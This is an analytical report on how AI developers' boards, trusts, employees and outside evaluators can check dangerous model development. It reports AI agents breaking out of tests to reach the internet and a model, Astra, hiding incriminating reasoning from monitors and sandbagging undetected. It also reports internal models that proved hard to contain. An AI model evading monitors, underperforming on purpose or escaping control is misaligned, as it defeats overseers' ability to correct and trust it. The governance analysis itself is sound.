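OpenAI's leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. The committee also has regular contact with the safety and security teams, which may give a worried employee another way to reach it. But those employees work for the same executives. Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher, described the problem in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo 2024). Under the procedures at the time, the chief executive appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group, and the board relied on that group for the information it needed to counterbalance the chief executive. If the group decided that a warning was not a real problem, it could recommend doing nothing.

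Caputo models his remedy on independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The board would ratify appointments to the safety teams and protect their members from dismissal, and the teams would have a budget that did not depend on the company's growth. He concedes that this would slow decisions. It would also address the right problem, because adding another expert to the committee would not help it ask about dangers that nobody has mentioned.

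The Hugging Face incident is a good example. After the warning in May, another warning sign came on June 27, when OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The break-in came two weeks later. The leaders in charge had missed the significance of the May warning, so they could not have explained it to the committee. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that the committee knew about the early signs. Its known role began after the break-in, when it oversaw the investigation and received regular briefings on the new security controls, according to OpenAI (2026).

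A release veto would not have stopped a model that OpenAI never planned to release. The committee's formal remit also covers development, but to use that authority it would need to hear about dangerous tests before they start. The briefings that OpenAI described in 2024 were about major releases.

The committee also appears to lack staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". A few full-time investigators with access to test logs would probably help the committee more than another director would, since they could look for problems that management had missed.

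Even an honest and complete briefing may become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told it to underperform, it could do so undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra breaks safety rules more often in ordinary use, and its tests suggest that it breaks them less often. But a committee that relies on test results needs to know how easily the model could fake them.

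### If a veto threatens a stock-market listing

OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. If the committee blocked OpenAI's most important new model three weeks before the sale, it would in some ways be in a stronger position than the board was in 2023. It would have a contract behind it, and it would be asking for a delay, which is much easier to accept than the dismissal of a popular leader. The company's directors would also have a legal duty to ignore the share price when they responded.

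But far more money would be at stake. When OpenAI restructured, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, and other investors and current and former employees held 47%. Many of the people who would have to carry out the committee's decision would lose money because of it. The Foundation itself held 26%, a stake worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. That stake pays for its charitable work, so a committee member could sincerely worry that a lower share price would mean less money for medical research grants.

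Management could get around the committee without openly defying it. It could argue that the dispute was about product quality and not safety, or offer an extra safeguard in return for approval. It could also release the model to a small group of customers and call that a test. The committee might not find much support from the rest of the board, because two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The committee's best protection might be to publish its reasons, so that investors and employees would know which danger they were being asked to accept. The directors in 2023 explained too little and lost support as a result.

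The two delays Kolter described don't show what would happen in such a dispute, because nobody resisted them. The committee's legal position could also change with the listing. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will remain in force afterward.

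## Who appoints the board and who can remove it

Directors can more freely oppose a chief executive who can't remove them. At most companies the shareholders elect the board, so a founder who holds most of the votes chooses the people who are supposed to supervise him. Anthropic gave the right to elect most of its directors to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no part of the company. The board's independence then depends on who picks the trustees and who can take away their right to elect directors.

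### How the Trust works

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) describes the Trust as a group of experts in AI and ethics who would gain the power to elect a majority of Anthropic's board over time. Morley, Berger and Simmerman all advised Anthropic on the Trust's legal design. The Trust elects directors, and can remove those it elected, through a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing and carries no vote on ordinary shareholder business. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Trust has had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats since February 2026.

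Sitting trustees fill the Trust's own five seats by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must give advance notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Trustees may not own Anthropic shares, and Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of its management and investors.

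Three votes make a majority whether the Trust has four members or five. Three trustees can therefore choose the Trust's directors, pick new trustees, and decline to renew the other trustees' terms. Shareholders and the public have no vote on these decisions. The annual Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026) ends with a commentary by the Trust, which shows outsiders some of what the trustees think.

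Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the four trustees as of October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist who also advises the US government. None of them made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, puts AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have. Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who joined OpenAI's safety committee in September, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024.

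Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Given their backgrounds, the trustees may be very good at choosing directors but are less well placed to notice omissions in a Risk Report.

A trustee who owns no shares can still have something to gain from the company, such as a job. The fifth seat became vacant in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But trustees who know that the company hires from the Trust might be slower to oppose it, and a waiting period of a year or two before they could join the company would reduce that worry.

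The Trust also has to learn of a danger before it can act. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to tell the Trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Those examples would cover handing a dangerous model to another company, but not testing or using one inside Anthropic. For internal dangers, the trustees depend mostly on the briefings and reports that the Responsible Scaling Policy promises them.

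Even a well-informed Trust would act slowly. Its main power, apart from a few approvals under the safety policy, is over who sits on the board. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they appointed to act, or replace them with people who would, and those directors would then have to win a vote. This process could work against a chief executive who had been taking too many risks for months, but it would be too slow to stop an AI agent that breaks out of a test overnight.

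### One resignation and the Trust's majority

In May 2026 Jay Kreps, one of the four directors the Trust had elected, resigned from the board. The Trust had not replaced him by October 7, when loops described the board.

| Who elects them | Directors on October 7, 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Trust (four seats) | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |
| Holders of common stock (two seats) | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
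| Holders of voting preferred stock (one seat) | Yasmin Razavi |

The Trust's directors could outvote the others four to three when every seat was filled. If one of the Trust's seats was vacant, the same disagreement would end in a three-to-three tie, which the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break. If the Trust's directors wanted to delay a model and the other three did not, Amodei would therefore have decided whether the board overruled him. He would lose the tie-breaking vote if he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would if the board was voting on his dismissal, but a tied motion to dismiss him would normally fail anyway.

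Boards rarely split this neatly, and Hastings might side with management or Razavi with the Trust. But the Trust lost its majority without anyone attacking it. One director left, which loops presumes was because of a conflict of interest. The trustees then did not fill the seat for more than four months, though they could have restored their majority at any time by doing so. The seat was apparently still empty in late October, when Reuters named the same three outside directors in its report on the share offering.

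The charter could prevent this by requiring the Trust to name a temporary director within a few weeks, or by letting its remaining directors cast the missing vote.

The Trust's majority is also vulnerable because one of its four seats requires an additional approval, as Zinner notes. If whoever gives that approval rejected every candidate, the trustees could fill only three of the seven seats.

### The founders' share

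In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve special voting stock for the founders. The S-1, filed on October 26, set out the terms, and the final prospectus kept the founders' 50.1% and the Trust's four seats. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

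The seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through a company they own together. It carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the three directors the Trust doesn't choose. Ordinary Class A shares, including those the public can buy, carry the other 49.9%, so the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that issuing new stock can't dilute the founders' share of the votes.

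This separates control from ownership almost completely. Each of the seven founders has about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The founders together own about 10% of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They would then own about 2% of the company but still hold a majority of the general vote.

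The chief executive may regain some of the votes on donated shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities.

If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote their share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. If a simple majority of the remaining founders is enough, four people can decide a shareholder vote today, and two could when only three founders are left.

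The listing also gave the founders control of the vote for the last of the seven board seats, which outside investors holding preferred stock used to fill. A vacancy among the Trust's directors would therefore be more serious than it was in October, because it would leave the board evenly split between three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by the founders.

When the founders' share lapses, ordinary shareholders will decide who fills those three seats. Reuters reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, so shareholders who dislike a safety decision can't replace all their directors at once. The Trust will still elect its four directors. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, which would give its five part-time trustees far more responsibility than they have today.

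### Who can change or end the Trust

The Trust's stock has no expiry date, but other people can change the Trust's powers. In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and that the company had not published the details. If the majority required to do so was low enough for a few large investors to reach, the Trust could act only with their permission.

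Under the charter in force in October 2026, converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders. Nothing else in the charter let shareholders override the Trust, so loops concluded that any way of ending it without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was then still secret.

After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. This fits with Anthropic's plan to issue another new class of stock, Class E, to employees other than the founders. Class E stock pays nothing and has a vote only on limited matters, and employees lose it if they join a rival. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders alone cannot remove the main check on them, despite their majority in ordinary votes.

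The founders' need for employees' votes is a good safeguard against a quiet change, because they would have to explain to their own staff, many of whom joined Anthropic because of its position on safety, why the Trust should lose its powers. It may be a poor safeguard in a crisis. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with Sam Altman within days of his dismissal, although they knew little about the board's reasons. If the Trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei and Anthropic's staff reacted in the same way, the founders and employees might have enough votes to take away the Trust's powers without anyone threatening to resign.

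There are still reasons to want an override. The trustees choose their own successors, so mistakes could build up over the years. Three trustees could come under the influence of a government or a rival company, or use their power over the board for purposes unrelated to safety. If nobody could overrule them, the Trust would be a single point of failure. But the people most likely to use the override are the people the Trust is meant to restrain. Requiring a delay of several months and publication of both sides' reasons would keep the override available while making it harder to use in a panic.

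Anthropic has also planned for what happens if the Trust's stock disappears or ends up with someone who has no commitment to its mission. Reuters reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This offers limited protection because the purpose is responsible AI development for the long-term benefit of humanity, which directors on both sides of almost any dispute about a model could claim to be serving.

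### Which agreements are public

For the Trust's first three years, outsiders could not verify most of this. Four days before the S-1, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed.

The S-1 came with 33 exhibits. According to Rijo, they include the trust agreement, the founders' agreement, the charter and bylaws, an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement. This is a big improvement because lawyers can now look for weak points in the Trust before a dispute. The Voting Agreement may be missing, since Rijo doesn't list a document by that name. The Trust was apparently a party to that agreement, and before the filing, loops worried that it might bind the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

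Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including the revenue targets that some of Google's funding depends on. Companies routinely do this to protect their prices. But those targets would help outsiders judge how much a long safety pause would cost the company, and therefore how much pressure its directors would face to end one.

### What the structure protects against

Unlike shareholders at an ordinary company, Anthropic's can't punish a costly safety decision by voting out the directors who made it. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, according to Zinner, but hold a class of stock with no vote on general matters. When Amodei delayed training the next model in November, less than two weeks after the listing, no group of investors could have forced him to reverse the decision by threatening to remove him, a protection few chief executives of newly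 listed companies have.

Investors can apply pressure in other ways, however. Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal either, but its job offers helped to reverse it. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with much of its computing power. After the share sale, Anthropic could still ask Google for another $10 billion, but Google can tie that funding to revenue targets. A pause that reduced sales could therefore also reduce the money available to pay for the pause. Zinner rightly cautions that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic.

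Anthropic's spending commitments may limit its ability to delay a model more than any investor does. It has about $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, more than enough to cover that first year. The company could therefore easily afford a delay of six weeks, but it might not be able to afford one of two or three years, however the votes are divided, because it would owe the money whether or not it had a new model to sell.

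The case against founder control is that nobody outside can correct the founders if their judgment fails. All seven worked at OpenAI before they started Anthropic, and they built the company on the belief that careful developers should stay at the frontier. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a plan to have AI improve itself, based on the view that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. If that view is mistaken, or leads the company to accept too much risk, the founders are likely to share the error, so seven votes would give little more protection than one.

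The Trust is the only part of this structure whose members might see the matter differently and have the power to act. Both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, hold Trust seats, so the committee depends on the Trust. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell is a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, so they may need help judging the evidence management gives them. OpenAI's committee has two AI researchers, but three of its members also help run the business.

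It is hard to say whether a lack of technical expertise or a lack of independence is worse for a committee. A committee can hire technical experts, but it can't easily become independent if its members help run the business. Anthropic's committee, however, would have to recognize that it needed technical help and ask for it.

### Controlling owners at other developers

Founder control is common in technology. According to figures Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's founders have less power over their board than several rivals' owners have over theirs, because the founders' share elects only three of the seven directors.

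Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so Alphabet's board has final authority over DeepMind's models. Alphabet's proxy statements, which it sends to shareholders before annual meetings, show that its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes through shares with ten votes each. Together they can elect every director. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more legal independence after Google bought the company in 2014, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Neither founder is Alphabet's chief executive, so the person who makes the decisions is separate from the people who elect the board. But the founders would have to care enough about a particular model to intervene, and Alphabet's directors also have to supervise its search, advertising and cloud businesses.

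Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman, and he controls about 61% of the votes, according to the company's 2025 proxy statement. Outside shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals to give every share one vote, and he has used his votes to defeat them. If Meta's directors tried to stop him from releasing a model, he could replace them. They could still argue with him, resign in protest or tell the public what they knew, and he might listen. But his power to replace them makes his judgment a single point of failure for both executive decisions and board oversight.

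Elon Musk is in a similar position at xAI, which became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, but Musk runs the company and controls most of its votes. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024 without announcing it. The people who control a company's votes can remove a public purpose from its charter unless somebody else has to agree to the change.

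## Employees as a check on their own company

An owner who controls the board still needs employees to train, test and deploy a model. Employees often see a danger before the directors do, as some of OpenAI's staff did in May 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. Few of them can stop a model on their own authority, so most have to persuade someone who can, or refuse to help.

### Five ways to object

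| What the employee does | What they need to know | Whom it reaches | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports internally | That a safeguard is missing or someone broke a rule | Whoever handles complaints, and perhaps the board | Good relations with managers |
| Refuses a task | What the task is for | Usually just their manager | The assignment, or the job |
| Joins colleagues in a public demand | That enough others agree | The company's leaders and the public | Little if many join, more for the organisers |
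| Resigns | Enough to decide that staying is wrong | Colleagues, and the public if they explain why | Salary, shares not yet earned, and access to information |
| Discloses to outsiders | Facts that will hold up if the company denies them | A regulator, lawmakers or the press | The job, a lawsuit, perhaps a career |

One employee can report a dangerous test, but refusing to run it often stops it only if everyone who could run it also refuses. Suppose ten employees know about the test and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it. There is then an 89% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Now suppose any of the ten could run the test, and each has an independent 70% chance of refusing. All ten will refuse only 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), so a manager who keeps asking will nearly always find someone willing to run it. Refusal works better when the task requires a rare skill or a particular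 person's approval.

These numbers are invented, and the 89% assumes that people are not afraid to report. If a colleague's dismissal cuts each person's chance of reporting from 20% to 5%, the chance that at least one of the ten reports falls to 40%. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure, because fear can silence all ten people at once.

### Anthropic's reporting channel

Anthropic has a channel for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025, the company described it as a way to anonymously notify one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, read an earlier reporting policy and noted that the officer was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Complaints about the officer went to Anthropic's president. Reports pass through software from an outside company, NAVEX. Employees can use it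 on a personal device and get a password that lets them exchange further messages without giving their names.

Anthropic revised the procedure in February 2026. It says the new version has more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible breach. The informal route should help, because someone who sees only one piece of a problem often can't tell whether it breaks a rule.

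Version 3.4 of the policy gives employees a second recipient for their reports besides the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, record what it finds and protect the employee from retaliation. The quarterly updates to the board cover all reports, including those the company could not substantiate, so directors can see which complaints management rejected. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

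The policy doesn't require the director who receives complaints about the officer to come from outside management. Daniela Amodei is both Anthropic's president and a director, so sending such complaints to her, as the old procedure did, would satisfy the new rule. Having a director elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive them would be an improvement.

The channel is also narrow. AIWI pointed out that the earlier procedure covered only breaches of the scaling policy and left other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. An employee who thinks a decision the policy permits is reckless has no breach to report. The breaches Anthropic found in its own 2024 review were small and procedural, such as finishing a round of evaluations three days late.

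Version 3.4 also limits non-disparagement clauses, in which a person promises not to criticise a company. Anthropic will not impose one that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns, and any clause it offers must leave them free to reveal that the clause exists. The ordinary duty to keep secrets still applies, so a former employee can call the company reckless but may not be free to publish the test result that convinced them.

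### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreements were much harsher. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise itself. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused, and said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

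Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, including some with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' shares. Later that month OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promises. The threat could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never meant to carry it out, since a departing employee could not know that.

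Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, but that the company had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people raising safety concerns.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up clauses that stop staff criticising them over risks, and to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sympathetic but said the safety argument had begun to feel tedious, because the harms so far "have been funnier than they have been terrifying". Whistleblowers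 who warn of something that hasn't happened yet will often meet this reaction, though the break-ins of 2026 have made it harder to defend.

In response to the letter, OpenAI said it already had an anonymous hotline. It later published a Raising Concerns Policy, and its 2025 Preparedness Framework directs complaints about breaches of the framework to that policy. The policy covers misconduct in general, so it is broader than Anthropic's channel, but Anthropic specifies more clearly who receives a report and when the board hears about it.

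### Whom California's law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of these employees legal protection. It applies to a "covered employee", someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring people. The law protects reports of two kinds:

- that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk;
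- that the company has violated SB 53's own rules for AI developers.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report, not proof.

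An employee can report the problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who has authority to investigate or fix it. The company may not use a contract to prevent the report or retaliate against the employee for making it. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report.

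Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except that an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. These requirements partly fill a gap in Anthropic's policy, which has no special route for complaints about the chief executive.

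SB 53's definition of a covered employee leaves out many people who might notice a safety problem. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for their risks probably falls outside it, and so does a contractor. They can rely on California's general whistleblower law, but that protects reports of suspected illegality, and much of what is dangerous in AI development is legal. SB 53 also doesn't protect an employee who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator.

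The law also sets a high standard for danger. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody. An employee who had reported the warning of May 2026 to the attorney general would have had to argue that an agent with unauthorised internet access was a sign of a disaster as large as the law describes, or that OpenAI was breaking SB 53's rules. A careful lawyer could probably make that argument, but a worried engineer might not want to risk their career on it.

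### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni, an early member of Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment and also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

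A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They argued that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal a month earlier.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally, not in writing, that it dismissed him "because of the way I communicated with METR". He responded that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still writing its policies while the work went on, and that he made every effort to follow them as they stood.

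Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He says he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company gave her that access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages then appeared among her own. She said she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

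The three also denied leaking information for an article in The Information about OpenAI making models harder to monitor. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them or given them a chance to answer.

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, and told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. After the letter appeared, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said its work required a high degree of trust. It did not publicly connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

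There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's position. Safety researchers see details of unreleased models and security holes that attackers would want. Someone who repeatedly shares such material without permission compromises its secrecy, even with good motives. Employers also have ordinary reasons not to publish evidence against named individuals.

The two accounts conflict most directly over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says the researchers "violated clear policies", while the letter says that in Korbak's case the policies were still taking shape. Somebody with access to the documents could largely settle this by comparing the date of each rule with the date of each contact. The dates wouldn't show whether OpenAI would have dismissed other employees for the same breaches, which matters just as much in judging whether this was retaliation.

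The public doesn't know which rules OpenAI had in mind, what information the three allegedly mishandled, who decided to dismiss them, or whether the Safety and Security Committee knew beforehand. News coverage up to October 11 reported no reply from any of the three oversight bodies. The committee is the best placed of them to investigate, because members of the Safety Advisory Group work for the executives whose decision they would examine.

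SB 53 might not help the researchers even if their account is right. All three probably counted as covered employees, but the law does not protect reports to METR or to staff at rival companies. The researchers would have to show that some other report, perhaps to a manager, contributed to the dismissals.

They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI announced an agreement that gave METR continuing access inside the company. They also feared that colleagues would stop raising concerns, which is much harder to check. OpenAI sent its staff an internal memo about the dispute, so staff may understand the reasons for the dismissals better than outsiders do. But an employee who still can't tell what Korbak did wrong will probably talk less to outside evaluators.

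### Pressure from inside and outside

Wang had coined the term "pacing" used in the title of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition that AI company employees published on July 28. Over 1,100 people signed, including 394 from OpenAI by the three researchers' count. The petition asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research, but it did not ask any company to pause.

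According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly endorsed the employee petition, and Dario Amodei signed it. Employees there took little risk by agreeing with their own leaders. At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg published an argument against the petition's approach on the same day, yet the company's chief scientist signed the petition. The petition shows that some senior staff are concerned about the speed of AI research, but not how many of them would defy an employer that wanted to go faster.

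Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, accusing it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Within days, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down.

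On October 5, Coxon told the New York City Council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in human extinction (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also testified. Representatives of four AI companies told the council that they were focused on safety. Before the hearing, the council's speaker had invited other current and former employees to come forward, confidentially if they preferred (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*).

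Coxon's resignation probably did more to change the public debate than any internal complaint could have. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention to AI risk after the resignation, and says that statements by the chief executives then increased it. But the news reports describe a warning about the whole industry rather than a named model that someone should hold back. A city council also has little power to hold back a model.

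The doubts had become more specific by November 24, when Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

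"Many" is imprecise, and employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than average. Still, staff who work with these models know more about them than almost anyone else, and they were concerned about particular existing systems. Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying training its next model. Staff pressure may have contributed, but he could equally have been acting on the evidence that worried them.

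### Why staff may stay quiet

Employees of AI companies often own shares in them, so a delayed model can cost them money. Employees lose their unvested shares if they leave, so some may prefer to wait another year before objecting. However, an employee who has already sold several million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign, so Anthropic's stock-market listing may make some of its staff more independent.

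Secrecy reduces the number of people who could object. In July 2026, Anthropic limited who could see unredacted Risk Reports, saying that some information was too sensitive to share across a growing company. Such limits make leaks and theft less likely. But if three people know about a dangerous test instead of ten, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that anyone does falls from 89% to 49%.

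People who join Anthropic for its responsible practices may be quicker to report a breach. But most of them probably also share its founders' belief that it should stay at the frontier, and those who lose that belief tend to leave. OpenAI lost many safety researchers this way in 2024. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people there who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying teams were gaining influence. Resignations may alert the public, but they also leave fewer sceptics inside the company to review later test results.

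Employees do not always push toward caution. The kind of staff revolt that brought Altman back in 2023 could also overturn a committee's decision to block an important model.

Even a well-meant disclosure can backfire. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that a leak to The Information undermined their attempt to get several companies to agree on limits for models that people can't monitor, though whoever leaked it may have thought they were helping.

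## Outside evaluators who work by the company's consent

Employees who object can lose their jobs and their shares. Outside evaluators have less to lose, but they see only what the company agrees to show them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to show them much more than before.

An external backstop needs early information about a danger, the power to halt a model, and a position the company cannot revoke. The new agreements give evaluators better information, but neither of the other two.

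### What an outsider adds

Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also don't show whether the company's monitors cover every use of a model, or how staff respond when something looks wrong. An embedded assessor, meaning an outside evaluator with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer, can examine both.

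The main benefit is a second judgement from someone who has seen the private evidence. Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 said that its research had accelerated by less than a factor of two. The private version was more tentative, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Doubling the pace of progress is one way to meet the automated research threshold in Anthropic's policy, so the caveat's absence from the public report mattered. The public learned of the caveat because METR had read the private version.

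Preparing evidence for an outsider can itself reveal problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while staff were assembling test transcripts to share with METR, they noticed a set that the company's July search for break-ins had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, earlier than the other three. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

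Outsiders can also introduce failures. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and a misconfiguration had connected those tests to the internet.

### METR's access at Anthropic

In September, Dario Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators continuing access so that they could check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team's six members have company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

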